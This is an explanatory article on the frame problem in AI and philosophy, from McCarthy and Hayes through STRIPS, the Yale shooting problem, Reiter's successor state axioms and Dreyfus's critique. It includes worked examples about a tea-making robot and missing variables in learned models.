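# The frame problem and how learned models choose which variables are relevant

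## The question and its terms

In artificial intelligence and philosophy, the frame problem is the problem of how a reasoner keeps track of a changing world. It arose in writing programs that plan in formal logic, where programmers needed a way to state what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Hayes named the problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969). Philosophers later used the name for the wider question of how anyone, human or machine, picks out the few facts that matter from the enormous number that do not. Both versions assume that the relevant facts are among those available to the reasoner. Often they are not, which is a further problem for both planning programs and systems that learn from data.

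### One cup, three questions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes a robot that has to take a tea-cup out of a cupboard. The robot keeps a database of many sentences about its surroundings, including where the cup is, how warm the room is, how its own arms are bent, today's date, and the colour of the tea-pot. Each sentence gives the value of a variable, which is any feature of a situation that can take different values. Planning researchers call a variable a fluent if its value can change from one situation to the next, as the cup's location can.

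The technical frame problem is how to state in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. When a robot picks up a cup, the cup's location changes, but the room temperature and the teapot's colour do not. This is obvious to a person, but a program that accepts only what follows strictly from its sentences cannot infer that the temperature and colour stayed the same from "after the robot takes the cup, the cup is in the gripper", because that sentence is consistent with the teapot having turned blue in the meantime. Someone could add a separate sentence for each thing that each action leaves alone, but the number of sentences soon becomes impractical. The usual starting point is the law of inertia, the default assumption that a fluent (a property that can change over time) keeps its value unless something is known to change it.

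Even if the database is correct after every movement, which of its sentences are relevant depends on the robot's task. When the robot takes a cup out of the cupboard, what matters is that the tea-pot can now fill the cup if the robot is making tea, or the patch of shelf where the cup stood if it is cleaning the cupboard. The relevance problem, which philosophers also call the epistemological frame problem, is how a reasoner finds which of the many things it knows bear on the matter at hand. *The Causal Frame Problem* (2017) quotes a version by Glymour: given a great deal of stuff and a task, "what is the relevant stuff for the task?"

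With the right background beliefs, almost any fact can bear on any other, so nobody can settle which facts are relevant by sorting them into topics in advance, such as kitchen facts for kitchen tasks. Chow (2013), in *What's the Problem with the Frame Problem?*, gives the example of tonight's football game and the beer in a friend's fridge. The two seem unrelated, but if the friend's favourite team was playing and he drinks too much whenever it wins, the result is good evidence about whether there is beer left. A robot that stores only forty sentences could read them all before each movement, but this would not work for a robot with anything like a person's stock of knowledge.

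The remaining question, the missing-variable problem, is what happens, and what anyone can do, when the model contains no representation of a variable that matters. Suppose the cup has a hairline crack. The database has the cup's location, its colour and perhaps its capacity, but no sentence about cracks and no vocabulary in which to write one. The robot pours in boiling water and the cup splits. Reading the database more carefully would not have helped. Robots also run into this problem in practice. In *Enhancing Cognitive Robotics with Commonsense through LLM-Generated Preconditions and Subgoals*, Bachner and Gamliel (2025) trace many failures at everyday tasks to hidden preconditions, which are conditions that must hold for an action to work but that the instructions leave out. Traditional planning programs need people to write these out, which takes a long time and often leaves gaps.

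A single object can raise all three questions. In the encyclopedia's example, a spoon may be resting in the cup, and if so, it moves with the cup. The technical frame problem concerns how to write the description so that the spoon moves and the tea-pot stays put. Relevance concerns whether the robot should consider spoons at that moment, among a million other things it has on record. If the database's builder never included spoons, the variable is missing.

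The literature uses the name "frame problem" for different questions. *ProRAC* (2025), which presents a method for reasoning about actions with language models, uses it in the technical sense, for the aspects of the world that an action leaves unchanged. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) uses it for the impossibility of examining every potentially relevant sequence of events. Miracchi, in *Updating the Frame Problem*, separates a narrow frame problem from a generalized one, which is the problem of designing a machine that uses information well enough to be competent at the tasks a genuinely intelligent agent can manage. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) treats the relevance question, "how to know which stones not to turn without turning them", as a real difficulty that some people have misinterpreted as the frame problem, and proposes to call it the problem of turning stones. Chow counts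 six forms of the frame problem. So a claim that someone has solved "the frame problem", or that nobody can, means little unless the reader knows which question its author meant.

### Planners

A planner is a program that starts from a description of the world and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. Nau (2025), in *Introduction*, a set of lecture slides on planning, puts it as prediction plus search: the program predicts the state that each possible action would produce, then searches among the predicted states. The description usually comes from a person. It names the objects, the fluents and the actions, and for each action it gives the preconditions and the effects. Adapted to the cup, the "take" action from Nau (2025), in *Deterministic Representation and Acting*, looks like this:

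```
take(robot, cup, place)
  preconditions: holding(robot) = nothing
                 location(robot) = place
                 location(cup) = place
  effects:       holding(robot) becomes cup
                 location(cup) becomes robot
```

The description contains no line about the tea-pot. The planner fills the gap by convention: in an action's effects, as planning slides from the University of Edinburgh have it, "anything not mentioned stays the same". Write s for a state, that is, a list giving every fluent a value, and a for an action. The new state then consists of

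- x = w, for every fluent x to which the effects of a assign a value w;
- x = v, for every other fluent x, where v is the value x already had in s.

The tea-pot was on the table in s, the effects of "take" assign it nothing, and so it is on the table afterwards.

Whether the convention gives the right location for the spoon depends on how the author represented it. If the starting state has location(spoon) = cupboard, the convention keeps that value after the cup has left the cupboard, which is wrong because the spoon went with it. If the starting state has location(spoon) = cup, keeping the value is right because the spoon is still in the cup. The rule and the action are the same in both cases, and only the set of values the author gave the variable differs.

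People who write planning descriptions leave things out on purpose. According to Nau's slides, the list of objects needs to include only those that matter at the chosen level of abstraction, and can omit details such as the physical characteristics of the robots and containers. The "take" action also omits how to grasp and lift a thing. Without such omissions, nobody could finish writing the description, and the planner would have far more to search through. The planner has full information about the starting state, but only "relative to the model", as Linköping University's *Classical Planning Problems and PDDL* (2019) puts it, meaning that the information covers the objects and properties someone specified. If the description doesn't mention cracks, the planner can't distinguish a cracked cup from a sound one. Nau's list of what can go wrong when a robot carries out a plan includes several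 problems of this kind, such as a gripper that slips on the doorknob and a door that turns out to be locked. If the description has no fluent for locks, the planner will send the robot to the door even when it is locked.

### Learned models

A learned model also turns information about a situation into an answer, but a person writes only the general form of the rule, and training on data determines the rest. The course slides *Supervised Learning* describe such a model as a family of equations that map one or more inputs to one or more outputs. An input is a variable whose values somebody supplies to the model, such as a column of a table, a pixel or a word. A parameter is a number inside the equations. Each setting of the parameters picks out one member of the family, and the whole family is the model's hypothesis class. Training is the search for a setting whose outputs come close to the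 right answers on a set of examples. Training therefore needs a measure of error, which course notes from the University of Cambridge call a loss function. It compares the prediction with the true answer, lower values are better, and designers can invent one to suit the task.

In an invented example, someone wants to predict how long a robot takes to fetch a cup and has a record of six trips. The inputs are the distance to the cupboard and a number printed on the cup.

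| Distance (metres) | Number on the cup | Time taken (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 | 14 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 12 |
| 3 | 5 | 18 |

The model is a weighted sum:

predicted time = b + w₁ × distance + w₂ × number

The model has three parameters: a constant b and one weight for each input column. Its error is the squared difference between predicted and actual time, summed over the six rows. Training starts with b = 5 and both weights at 1. The prediction for the first row is then 5 + 1 + 5 = 11 seconds, but the actual time is 8, so this row adds 9 to the error. The total over all six rows is 94. Training adjusts the three parameters to reduce this total and ends at b = 9, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 0, with a total error of 54.

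The weight on the printed number has gone to zero, so the number no longer affects any prediction. For this one table and task, training on the data has separated the relevant column from the irrelevant one, without anyone specifying that numbers on cups have nothing to do with fetching times.

With real measurements, an irrelevant column will nearly always keep some small weight by chance, so statisticians who want weights of exactly zero need a method that produces them. The lasso, described in Robert Tibshirani's *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, caps the sum of the weights' absolute values, which tends to make some of them exactly zero. Ridge regression, which penalises the squares of the weights, never sets a weight to exactly zero, as Ryan Tibshirani (2013) notes in *Modern regression 2*. Lecture slides by Guestrin (2021) explain how to select variables by shrinking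 weights. The procedure starts with "all possible features", which can only mean the columns somebody thought to collect, then shrinks some weights to zero and counts the remaining features as selected.

Further training cannot reduce the remaining error of 54, because the table has no column for the cupboard door. In the invented kitchen, the door was shut on the second, fourth and sixth trips, and opening it took the robot six seconds each time. The first two rows have the same inputs, 1 and 5, but their times are 8 and 14. Any rule that uses only these inputs must predict the same time for both rows, and the best compromise is 11, which is three seconds out on each. This is true even if the rule squares the columns, multiplies them together or feeds them through an enormous neural network. Although training can reduce a column's weight to zero, it cannot add a missing column. If a person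 adds one for the door, with 0 for open and 1 for shut, then 6 + 2 × distance + 6 × door fits all six rows exactly.

The leftover error may mean that something is missing, though a gripper that is randomly slow half the time would produce the same error. Sometimes there is no leftover error. If we keep only the first and last rows, where the near cupboard was open and the far one shut, 3 + 5 × distance fits perfectly, but its distance term wrongly includes the six seconds added by the shut door. On the next trip to the far cupboard, with the door open, the model will predict 18 seconds and the robot will take 12.

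A model can sometimes learn a variable that its inputs don't name, provided they contain information about it. If photographs from the robot's camera replaced the table, no pixel would be labelled "door", but the pattern of pixels would differ between an open door and a shut one, and a model with enough parameters might learn to compute a variable that tracks the difference. A model given only the table can't do this, because neither input carries any information about the state of the door. A system may therefore select a relevant variable from a list, build it from its data, or lack it altogether.

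### Why one answer leaves the other questions open

If the robot had a perfect account of what its actions leave unchanged, it would have a million correct sentences and no guidance about which of them to consult before it pours. If it instead had perfect judgement about relevance, it would think of the tea-pot's location exactly when needed, but it would still have to work out whether the last movement had changed that location. Its judgement could also cover only what the database holds, which does not include the crack. Chow argues that even within the relevance problem, solving one part can leave another unsolved. For example, a robot that never consults more than a hundred sentences has a manageable task, but nothing ensures that they are the right hundred. Supplying the missing variable does not settle matters either. Once someone adds a fluent for cracks, the planner has to carry one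 more value correctly through every action, and the robot has to think of one more fact before it pours the tea, though it can ignore that fact while it dusts the shelf.

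## Planning in logic, 1969 to 2001

Researchers met the technical frame problem first, because it obstructed a specific project. McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving, from sentences in its memory, that a course of action would achieve its goal. They split intelligence into a heuristic part, which searches for the solution, and an epistemological part, which describes the world in a way that lets the solution follow from the description. Their 1969 paper deals only with the epistemological part. To set search aside, they imagined a program, which they named the Missouri program, that does not look for proofs. A person supplies the steps, and the program checks them and acts once the proof is complete.

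The notation they used is the situation calculus. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody can write one out in full, so the program only ever holds some facts about it. McCarthy and Hayes treat a fluent as a function that takes a situation and returns a value: raining(x, s) is true if it is raining at place x in situation s. The expression result(p, σ, s) denotes the situation that comes about when person p carries out action σ in situation s. That situation may never occur, and a planner has to be able to consider such situations in order to compare actions before choosing one. With the names spelled out, their rule for opening a safe with a key is

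```
has(p, key, s) ∧ fits(key, safe) ∧ at(p, safe, s)
      →  open(safe, result(p, unlock(safe, key), s))
```

The sign ∧ means "and", and → means "if ... then". If person p has the key in situation s, the key fits the safe, and p is at the safe, then the safe is open in the situation that results when p unlocks it with the key.

### The telephone example

The frame problem appears in the paper when person p tries to telephone person q. The plan is to look up q's number in the phone book and dial it, and the task is to prove that p and q will then be in conversation. McCarthy and Hayes wrote down premises that seemed sufficient for the proof. Person p has a phone book and a telephone, and q is listed in the book and is at home. Anyone who has the book and looks up a listed person then knows that person's number. Anyone who has a telephone and dials the number of a person who is at home is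 then in conversation with that person.

The proof breaks down at the step where p dials. Looking up the number takes p from the starting situation, s₀, to a new one, s₁. The rule about dialling applies in s₁ only if p has a telephone and q is at home in s₁. The premises establish both facts only for s₀, and they don't rule out that p lost the telephone while looking up the number.

McCarthy and Hayes repaired the proof by lengthening the rule for looking up numbers. The new rule adds that, after the lookup, p still has everything p had before and q is still where q was. These additions make the proof work, but McCarthy and Hayes called them "quite ad hoc", and other actions would need their own. They wrote that n actions and m fluents might require mn such conditions. Later writers call these conditions frame axioms.

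A simple robot with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents has 100,000 pairs of an action and a fluent. If each action changes five fluents, 500 of those pairs are changes. Each of the other 99,500 needs a sentence saying that the action leaves the fluent as it was, for example that looking up a number doesn't change the colour of the wall. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in the lecture slides *Actions*, put the total at about twice the number of pairs, which is 200,000 here. A yes-or-no fluent needs one axiom to keep it true and another to keep it false, so each new action can add 2,000 more. Someone has to think of all these axioms, and the program has to reason with them.

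Many of the frame axioms would also be false. Schubert (1990) remarks in *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* that nothing guarantees in real life that q stays at home while p consults the book, because q can act too.

McCarthy and Hayes suggested three solutions but did not fully work out any of them. One borrows from programming, where an instruction such as location(p) := y gives one variable a new value and leaves every other variable alone. Similarly, an author could attach a group of fluents to what McCarthy and Hayes called a frame, name the ones an action changes, and presume the rest unchanged. Another adds an operator meaning "normally" to the logic. The third, which came from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's theory of counterfactuals, carries every fact over to the new situation and, when this produces a contradiction, uses his method to decide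 which facts to drop. For instance, after someone paints a red wall blue, the carried-over fact that the wall is red contradicts the fact that it is now blue, so the old fact is dropped.

### What can stop a call

McCarthy and Hayes introduced the "normally" operator mainly to address a different problem. In their telephone example, the call may fail even if p still has the telephone and q is still at home. Someone may have torn out the page with q's number or inked the number over, or the number may be misprinted or too new to be listed. The telephone system may be out of order, p may be blind, or q may be suddenly incapacitated. One could add a condition to the rule for each of these, but anyone can think of more, so no list of the conditions for an action's success is ever complete. Researchers now call this the qualification problem. It differs from the frame problem, which concerns the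 facts that a successful action leaves unchanged.

The new operator changes the rule to "if q is at home, then normally p's dialling q's number leads to a conversation." The program may conclude "probably Φ" from "normally Φ" as long as Φ is consistent with everything else on record. If the record contains kaput(Phone-system) and a rule that a dead system prevents conversations, the conclusion no longer follows. The program therefore doesn't have to prove in advance that the phone system works and that nobody has inked out the number.

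An exception can block the conclusion only if someone has given the language a way to express it, as with "kaput". If the language has no term for inked-out numbers, the program will still conclude that the call will probably succeed, even when the number the person needs is inked out. McCarthy and Hayes warned that these ideas were tentative and might prove useless in that form. They also opposed attaching a numerical probability to every sentence, partly because people do not ordinarily have the information to set the numbers.

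### STRIPS

The first widely used way around frame axioms came from a robot project at the Stanford Research Institute. An earlier system by Cordell Green had treated planning purely as theorem proving, with frame axioms for every action. Nilsson and Fikes (1970) describe the drawback in *STRIPS*, a research note written before their own program was complete. Green's system needed an axiom that objects stay put when the robot moves. If a plan depended on where box B was, the system might have to prove again after every movement that B had not moved.

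Nilsson and Fikes proposed the convention that later planners follow, of listing only what an action changes. They also took the computation of the new state out of the logic altogether. A theorem prover answers questions within one state, such as whether an action's preconditions hold or whether the robot has reached its goal. A separate procedure edits the list of facts to produce the next state. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, the published account, give the example of pushing an object k from place m to place n, which in words is:

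```
push(k, m, n)
  precondition:  robot at m, k at m
  delete list:   robot at m, k at m
  add list:      robot at n, k at n
```

Suppose the record has the robot and box B at place a, and box C at place c. Pushing B from a to d removes two facts and adds two. The program doesn't process the fact about C, so that fact stays in the record. For 100 actions that each change five fluents, the programmer writes about 1,000 list entries, five deletions and five additions per action, instead of 100,000 frame axioms or more. The time an update takes also depends on how many facts change, not on how many are in the record. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Drew McDermott later called this the "sleeping dog" strategy, because the program leaves a fact alone unless an action changes it.

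STRIPS also has a simple way to decide which actions are worth considering. It first tries to prove the goal from the current facts. If the proof gets stuck, STRIPS uses the unfinished proof to find relevant actions, which are those whose effects would allow the proof to continue. When the goal is for the robot to be at b, going to b is relevant because its add list contains that fact, and its preconditions become the next goal. This test of relevance works, but it relies on matching formulas against lists that a person wrote for a small world.

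The record stays accurate only if those lists are complete. Fikes and Nilsson note that when the robot goes somewhere, the record of which way it was facing must also be deleted, although the "go to" action does not mention direction. An author who forgets this leaves a false fact in the record, and the program cannot detect it. The method also assumes that nothing changes except through the listed actions. Facts persist because the editing procedure leaves them in place, and no sentence in the program states that they do. A researcher who wanted to prove what follows from a description of actions needed inertia as a sentence or a rule of inference.

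### Reasoning by default

Ordinary logic makes this hard because it is monotonic, meaning that adding a sentence never removes a conclusion, but the law of inertia has an open-ended set of exceptions. The encyclopedia's example is the rule "Moving an object does not change its colour", which is sensible until somebody moves an object into a pot of paint. If the rule is a plain sentence of logic, this case contradicts it, so whoever wrote the rule would have had to anticipate the pot of paint.

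People can give up a conclusion when they learn something new. In *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, Hanks and McDermott give the example of someone who usually meets an adviser on Thursdays and so expects to meet him next Thursday, but drops that expectation on hearing that the adviser will be out of town. Around 1980, several researchers built logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn in this way.

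Raymond Reiter's default logic adds rules of the form "if A holds, and B is consistent with everything else that follows, conclude C". Under his rule for inertia, the frame default, if x has a property before an action and it is consistent to suppose that x still has it afterwards, we conclude that it does. In an example from Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Alice is in a room, Bob and Carol are outside, and Bob enters. Anyone who enters is in the room afterwards, so Bob is in the room. By the frame default, Alice is still in the room, and by a matching default for properties that things lack, Carol is still outside. The matching default does not apply to Bob, because his being outside would contradict the conclusion that he is in the room.

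Defaults can conflict. Hanks and McDermott describe one reading of a standard example in which Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, Quakers are pacifists by default, and Republicans are non-pacifists by default. Applying either default blocks the other, which gives two consistent sets of conclusions, called extensions. By their definition, a conclusion follows only if it is in every extension, so the defaults leave open whether Nixon was a pacifist, which is reasonable in this case.

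McCarthy's circumscription goes about it differently. The author writes inertia with an escape clause:

- if fact f holds in situation s, and f is not abnormal with respect to event e in s, then f holds after e.

Many histories fit a set of sentences like this, including ones in which everything is abnormal. Circumscription keeps only the minimal histories, those for which no other history that fits the sentences has a proper subset of the same abnormalities. The conclusions are the statements true in all the minimal histories. McCarthy hoped that minimising abnormality would amount to minimising change, so that blocks would stay where they were and keep their colours unless someone moved or painted them.

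### The Yale shooting problem

In 1986 Hanks and McDermott, who were at Yale, tested this hope on a case with three events. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a person with it. Their description has four sentences:

1. The person is alive in the initial situation, S₀.
2. After any loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded when a shot happens, the person is dead afterwards, and being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
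4. Inertia holds, with the escape clause for abnormality.

No sentence mentions waiting, which is meant to be a time when nothing of interest happens. Anyone reading the story expects the person to die, but two histories are minimal.

| | S₀ | S₁, after loading | S₂, after waiting | S₃, after shooting | What is abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead, loaded | being alive, at the shot |
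| Unintended | alive | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | being loaded, during the wait |

Working forward in time gives the intended history. The person is alive at the start, and nothing makes loading abnormal for being alive, so the person is still alive in S₁. Sentence 2 implies that the gun is loaded in S₁. Nothing makes waiting abnormal for either fact, so the person is still alive and the gun is still loaded in S₂. The shot then kills the person, which requires one abnormality.

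The other history comes from reasoning backward from the end. If being alive is not abnormal with respect to the shot, then by sentence 3 the gun was not loaded in S₂. But it was loaded in S₁, so being loaded must have been abnormal with respect to waiting. In this history the gun becomes unloaded during the wait and the person survives. This history also contains one abnormality.

A history with no abnormalities is impossible, because the gun would stay loaded through the wait and sentence 3 would then produce an abnormality at the shot. Each history in the table has one abnormality, and the two abnormalities are different, so neither set contains the other and both are minimal. Circumscription does rule out other odd histories, such as one in which the person dies of natural causes during the wait. The shot from the loaded gun still counts as abnormal under sentence 3, so this history has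 the intended history's abnormality plus another. Circumscription therefore yields only what the two surviving histories share, namely that the person is alive until the shot and afterwards is either alive or dead.

Hanks and McDermott got the same result when they replaced circumscription with default logic, and again with a third logic that McDermott had helped to develop. Representing time differently did not help either. They noticed that the abnormality comes at the last event in the intended history, but during the wait in the unintended one. Yoav Shoham had proposed a logic that prefers histories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, and this preference selects the history in which the victim dies. But abnormalities don't always happen as late as possible. If several years pass between the wait and the shot, it is reasonable to think that the gun is no longer loaded.

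Hanks and McDermott's deeper complaint was that such repairs defeated the purpose of circumscription. It was supposed to be a general-purpose addition to logic that would minimise things in the right way by itself. If a researcher has to know the right answer before looking for a formula that delivers it, the formula explains nothing. Lifschitz, who worked on circumscription himself, later pointed out a gap in their case against default logic. They had tried a default that assumes things are not abnormal instead of Reiter's own frame default. By his account, people still came away doubting that default logic could solve the frame problem.

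### Successor state axioms

Some researchers gave up on a general theory of defaults and instead asked which actions could have changed each fluent. Andrew Haas proposed this approach in 1987 and Schubert developed it. In Schubert's example, a room contains a man, a robot and a cat. The man walks across the room, while the robot picks up a box with the cat inside and carries it elsewhere. The cat is still the same colour, because its colour could have changed only if the man or the robot had painted or dyed it, and neither did. This argument uses one axiom listing the ways in which colours change, which Schubert calls an explanation closure axiom, rather than separate axioms about how walking and carrying affect colour.

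In 1991 Reiter turned the idea into a systematic procedure. Brachman and Levesque derive his result for the fluent Broken. They write do(a, s) for the situation that results from action a in situation s. A fragile object breaks when a robot drops it, an object next to a bomb breaks when the bomb explodes, and repairing a broken object mends it. Let P stand for "a is the dropping of x and x is fragile, or a is the explosion of a bomb next to x", and let N stand for "a is the repair of x". With ¬ for "not", the effects are

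```
(1)   P  →   Broken(x, do(a, s))
(2)   N  →  ¬Broken(x, do(a, s))
```

These are ordinary descriptions of what actions do, gathered by fluent instead of by action. The next step is an assumption. The author declares that P and N cover every way in which an action can change whether something is broken:

```
(3)  ¬Broken(x, s) ∧  Broken(x, do(a, s))  →  P
(4)   Broken(x, s) ∧ ¬Broken(x, do(a, s))  →  N
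```

By (3), if x was whole and is now broken, one of the listed causes of breakage must have occurred. Turned around, (3) becomes: if x was whole and none of those causes occurred, x is still whole. This is a frame axiom, but one that covers every action at once, because the letter a can stand for any action whatever. For any action there are now three possibilities. If P holds, x is broken afterwards, by (1). If N holds, x is whole afterwards, by (2). If neither holds, (3) and (4) exclude any change. Provided that P and N never hold together, a single sentence expresses all of this:

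```
Broken(x, do(a, s))  ↔  P ∨ (Broken(x, s) ∧ ¬N)
```

The sign ↔ means "if and only if", and ∨ means "or". Under the successor state axiom for Broken, an object is broken after an action if and only if either the action broke it, or it was already broken and the action did not mend it.

Two such axioms describe the Yale gun:

```
Loaded(do(a, s))  ↔  a = load ∨ Loaded(s)
Alive(do(a, s))   ↔  Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))
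```

After loading, the gun is loaded. Waiting does not load the gun, but it was loaded before the wait, so it is still loaded afterwards. The shot is therefore fired from a loaded gun, and the person is dead in S₃. The history in which the gun unloads itself now contradicts the axiom for Loaded, so ordinary deduction rules it out without minimising. Working backwards now gives the same result. The person is alive in S₃ only if they were alive and the gun was not loaded in S₂. That requires the gun not to have been loaded in S₁, which is false because it had just been loaded. Soutchanski (2025), in *Introduction to Situation Calculus*, calls this backward rewriting regression. It reduces a question about the end of a sequence of actions to a question about its start.

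Reiter's scheme needs one successor state axiom per fluent and one precondition axiom per action. For 1,000 fluents and 100 actions, that makes 1,100 axioms, compared with 200,000 frame axioms. A complete count also includes axioms stating that differently named actions are different, which are needed to prove, for example, that waiting is different from loading. This takes 4,950 axioms, one for each pair of actions. Another 100 state that the same action on different objects counts as different acts. The total of 6,150 is still about a thirtieth of the number of frame axioms, and an author can produce the extra axioms mechanically. The successor state axioms are also fairly short, because each one mentions only the actions that affect its fluent. If every action changes five fluents, the 1,000 axioms together describe 500 effects.

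Schubert gives a further reason to prefer lists of causes over minimising change. Suppose a robot drops an object, fragile objects break when dropped, and the program has no information about whether this one is fragile. Under a logic that minimises change, the program will conclude that the object did not break and therefore was not fragile, although the only basis for this is a preference for fewer changes. With explanation closure, both questions correctly stay open. If the program later receives the information that the object is broken and that the robot performed a single action, it can infer that the action was a drop. Schubert also shows that the sleeping dog strategy of STRIPS is sound deduction when backed by explanation closure axioms.

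Reiter called his result a simple solution "(sometimes)". Soutchanski lists its limits: actions must happen one at a time, have no duration that the logic can represent, and have definite outcomes, which excludes even a coin toss. The scheme handles the qualification problem by decree, leaving out "minor" qualifications and treating the listed preconditions as complete. In the telephone example, the conditions for dialling would not mention the inked-out number. Stating briefly what stays the same is also a different problem from computing it quickly. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, credits successor state axioms with solving the representational part of the frame problem and treats efficient inference as a further problem, which his own formalism addresses.

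### Indirect effects

Another limit Soutchanski lists is that an action must have no hidden indirect effects. Finding and stating such effects is the ramification problem. Schubert notes that moving the bottom block of a stack also moves the top one, and detecting this may take any number of inference steps.

The example of a spoon in a tea-cup shows why inertia alone is not enough to settle such cases. McCarthy and Hayes already had the law that if x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z, so a spoon in a cup in a cupboard is also in the cupboard. Suppose a robot moves the cup to the table. Either the spoon stays in the cup and leaves the cupboard, or it stays in the cupboard and leaves the cup. Each outcome changes one of the spoon's two locations, so a rule that favours the least change cannot be used to choose between them, much as in the shooting problem.

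Fikes and Nilsson handled derived facts by having the person describing the domain declare some predicates primitive. STRIPS stores the positions of two boxes as primitive facts and can derive from them that the boxes are next to each other. It records which positions that conclusion depends on and drops the conclusion when one of them changes. For the spoon, the person describing the domain could make "in the cup" the primitive fact, a choice that the logic itself did not determine.

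Whoever writes successor state axioms has to work the indirect effects into them by hand. For example, a spoon's location changes if someone moves the spoon, a cup containing it, or a tray holding that cup. Soutchanski calls it a strong assumption that someone has compiled all these effects, though the work is manageable where the dependencies are not circular. According to Schubert, it is hard to write axioms that capture every change in which objects are next to each other without an overly precise geometrical description of the room.

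Reiter's older frame default turned out to cope better here, after a discovery in a different field. In the programming language Prolog, a rule can contain a condition of the form "not C", which succeeds if the program fails to derive C. In 1987, Lifschitz recounts, Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux noticed that such rules behave like Reiter's defaults. The example of Alice and Bob then becomes a short program, here in the notation of later systems called answer set solvers:

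```
inside_after(X)  :- enters(X).
inside_after(X)  :- inside_before(X), not -inside_after(X).
-inside_after(X) :- -inside_before(X), not inside_after(X).
```

The sign ":-" means "if", and a minus sign marks a statement as false. Under the first line, anyone who enters is in the room afterwards. The other two lines keep people in or out unless the program derives the opposite. If Alice starts in the room and Bob enters from outside, the solver derives that both are in the room afterwards.

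These rules run in one direction only. In the shooting problem, the unintended history depended on using sentence 3 in reverse to infer that the gun was not loaded because the person was still alive. An implication in logic allows that inference, but a program rule does not. If the author writes the effect of the shot as a rule, nothing derives that the gun is unloaded, so it stays loaded.

The largest application Lifschitz describes is the RCS Advisor, a 2001 program for the Reaction Control System, which manoeuvred the Space Shuttle in space. The program checked whether the shuttle could still manoeuvre when several parts of the system had failed. Its description of flipping a switch stated only the direct effect, that the switch changes position, and left the indirect effects to rules describing how the device works. A version of the frame default kept the values on the wires as they were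 unless those rules changed them. According to Lifschitz, the program did not use explanation closure because that method does not extend easily to actions with indirect effects.

### What the solution presupposes

In his Stanford Encyclopedia article, Murray Shanahan, who published *Solving the Frame Problem* in 1997, judges the technical frame problem "more-or-less solved". He claims only that several solutions now exist that are adequate for research in logic-based AI. Lifschitz similarly considers the frame default fully vindicated by 2001. Both men helped to build the solutions they are judging, but they can point to working solvers and to the shuttle program.

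All of these solutions start from a vocabulary that a person has chosen. Fodor objected that the law of inertia holds only for a sensible choice of fluents. Somebody must also know which actions affect which fluents, and Schubert suspected that this requirement was the ultimate limit of his method. His conclusion about the cat's colour depends on the assumption that only the man, the robot and the cat are in the room. He knew of no uniform way to decide which agents are present in any given situation and what they can affect, and he thought that methods based on probability looked more promising for this.

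An omission can also do more harm once the axioms are complete in form. Suppose the designer of the tea-making robot never thought of boiling water as a cause of breakage and uses the axiom for Broken above. With only the effect axioms (1) and (2), the robot cannot prove whether a whole cup survives when boiling water goes in. With (3) added, it can prove that the cup survives, because pouring is neither a drop nor an explosion. The proof is valid, but its conclusion is false for a cup with a hairline crack, which will split.

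## The philosophers' wider problem, 1972 to 2025

From the 1970s on, philosophers asked whether a machine could choose for itself which facts and causes to consider. Several argued that it could not, at least with the methods AI researchers were then using.

### A bet on a horse

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus imagined a machine that bets on horse races. Usually a bettor can manage with the facts on the racing form, such as the horse's age, jockey, past performance and competition. Dreyfus conceded that a machine limited to these facts might beat an average handicapper, a person who forecasts races. But occasionally a fact that isn't on the form decides the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or a fight the jockey has just had with the owner. Human handicappers don't know all these facts either, but they can see that one matters when they come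 across it.

To match them, the machine would need facts about veterinary medicine, how people behave after quarrelling with an employer, and much else, as well as a way to find the relevant ones. The programmer could label facts by their use, so that the machine looks up everything under "horse-race betting". Dreyfus quotes a counterexample from the philosopher Charles Taylor. A jockey's mother died yesterday, and people often do less than their best just after a close relative dies. Nobody recording that generalisation would think to label it "horse racing", because it applies to many other activities too. The machine could instead collect everything connected with horses, jockeys and this jockey, but then it would also retrieve facts about centaurs and the fact that the jockey's second cousin has become a dogcatcher. It would still have to work out whether each fact could affect the race.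 It could never finish checking them all, but if it skipped some, it would sometimes miss one that a person would have caught.

Dreyfus argued that the natural remedy, a rule for which facts matter in which circumstances, leads to a regress. He had already raised this threat in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation. A knife has a different significance at a dinner table, in surgery and in a fight, so a machine can't use a rule about knives until it has established which situation it is in. To recognise a dinner, it has to pick out the features that mark dinners and ignore the rest, which takes another rule. That rule also applies only in some wider setting, which the machine must recognise too, and so on.

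In *Why artificial intelligence has brought scientists and philosophers together*, Crease (2019) retells the horse race example as a dispute between Dreyfus and Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory. Minsky proposes giving the robot a complete set of rules for betting, called a frame. Dreyfus names factors that the frame omits. AI researchers put a second frame around the first to identify those factors when they matter, and Dreyfus asks how the robot would know when to use the second frame. In the 1972 book, however, Dreyfus argues against AI researchers in general and quotes Minsky only afterwards, as conceding that programs which did well on small models "will not work efficiently when applied to large ones".

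In a 1998 lecture, Dreyfus said Minsky had thought that common sense would take about 100,000 facts. Dreyfus used a children's story in which Janet means to buy Jack a kite for his birthday, and a friend warns her that he already has one and will make her take it back. Any four-year-old understands that "it" means the new kite. A programmer could add the rule that people don't want two of the same thing, but it is hard to say whether to file it under birthdays, household objects or gifts. The rule is also false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies, and these exceptions have exceptions, such as a person who already has too many marbles.

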